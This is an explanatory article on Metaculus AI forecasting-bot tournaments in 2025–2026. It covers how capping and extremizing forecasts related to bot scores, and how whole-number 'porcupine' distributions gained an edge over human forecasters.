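Surveys of bot builders suggest that the best bots are not the ones with the most extreme forecasts, though the evidence is weak. If contests reward exaggeration, the most extreme bots might be expected to do best.

After the autumn 2025 tournament, 39 developers, including 29 prize winners, described their methods. Some had *capped* their bots' forecasts, for example by keeping them between 2% and 98%. Metaculus found that, among the prize winners, capping was the practice most strongly correlated with a higher score (0.48). But the counts are small. Seven of the top 15 winners capped their forecasts (47%), as did four of the other 14 (29%).

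The link did not appear in the next tournament, in spring 2026. Among bots that had answered at least 100 questions, Metaculus found a correlation of −0.03 between capping and average score. Bots that *extremized*, meaning their code pushed probabilities further towards 0% or 100%, tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.30. Neither result was statistically significant after allowing for the 33 features Metaculus tested. The autumn figure covers only prize winners, so the spring result doesn't flatly contradict it.

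The developers' accounts, which Metaculus published anonymously, are consistent with this. Several had tried extremizing and dropped it. One finished 20th in the autumn with a simple bot, then added extremizing and many other features and fell to about 63rd, although it is unclear which change caused the drop.

Capping might help because it reduces the penalty for confident mistakes. If a bot forecasts 99.9% and is wrong, a cap at 98% reduces its loss by 300 points, about the gap between third and fourth place in the spring. If the bot is right, the cap lowers its score by about 2 points. A bot would therefore gain from the cap if it misreads the question in more than about one in 150 such forecasts. A developer who knows that the bot makes such mistakes doesn't believe the 99.9% forecast, so capping it isn't gaming the score.

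The spring tournament also gave developers less reason to exaggerate their bots' forecasts than a winner-takes-all contest would, because it had nearly 300 questions and Metaculus shared the prize money among many developers. Developers have even less to gain from exaggerating the forecasts of a bot that is already overconfident.

The scoring did reward one kind of extreme forecast. Some questions with whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, originally took forecasts over a continuous range of values. Some developers had their bots put all the probability on whole numbers, producing what Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". If the answer must be a whole number from 0 to 20, only about a tenth of the 200 steps in a Metaculus forecast contain a possible answer, so the spikes can be nearly ten times as high as a smooth curve.

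The spikes are an honest forecast, because Airbus can only deliver a whole number of aircraft. But people have to draw their forecasts on a screen and can't easily make spikes, so the bots gained an advantage that had nothing to do with forecasting skill. When Metaculus notices this, it converts the question to one where forecasters assign a probability to each whole number.
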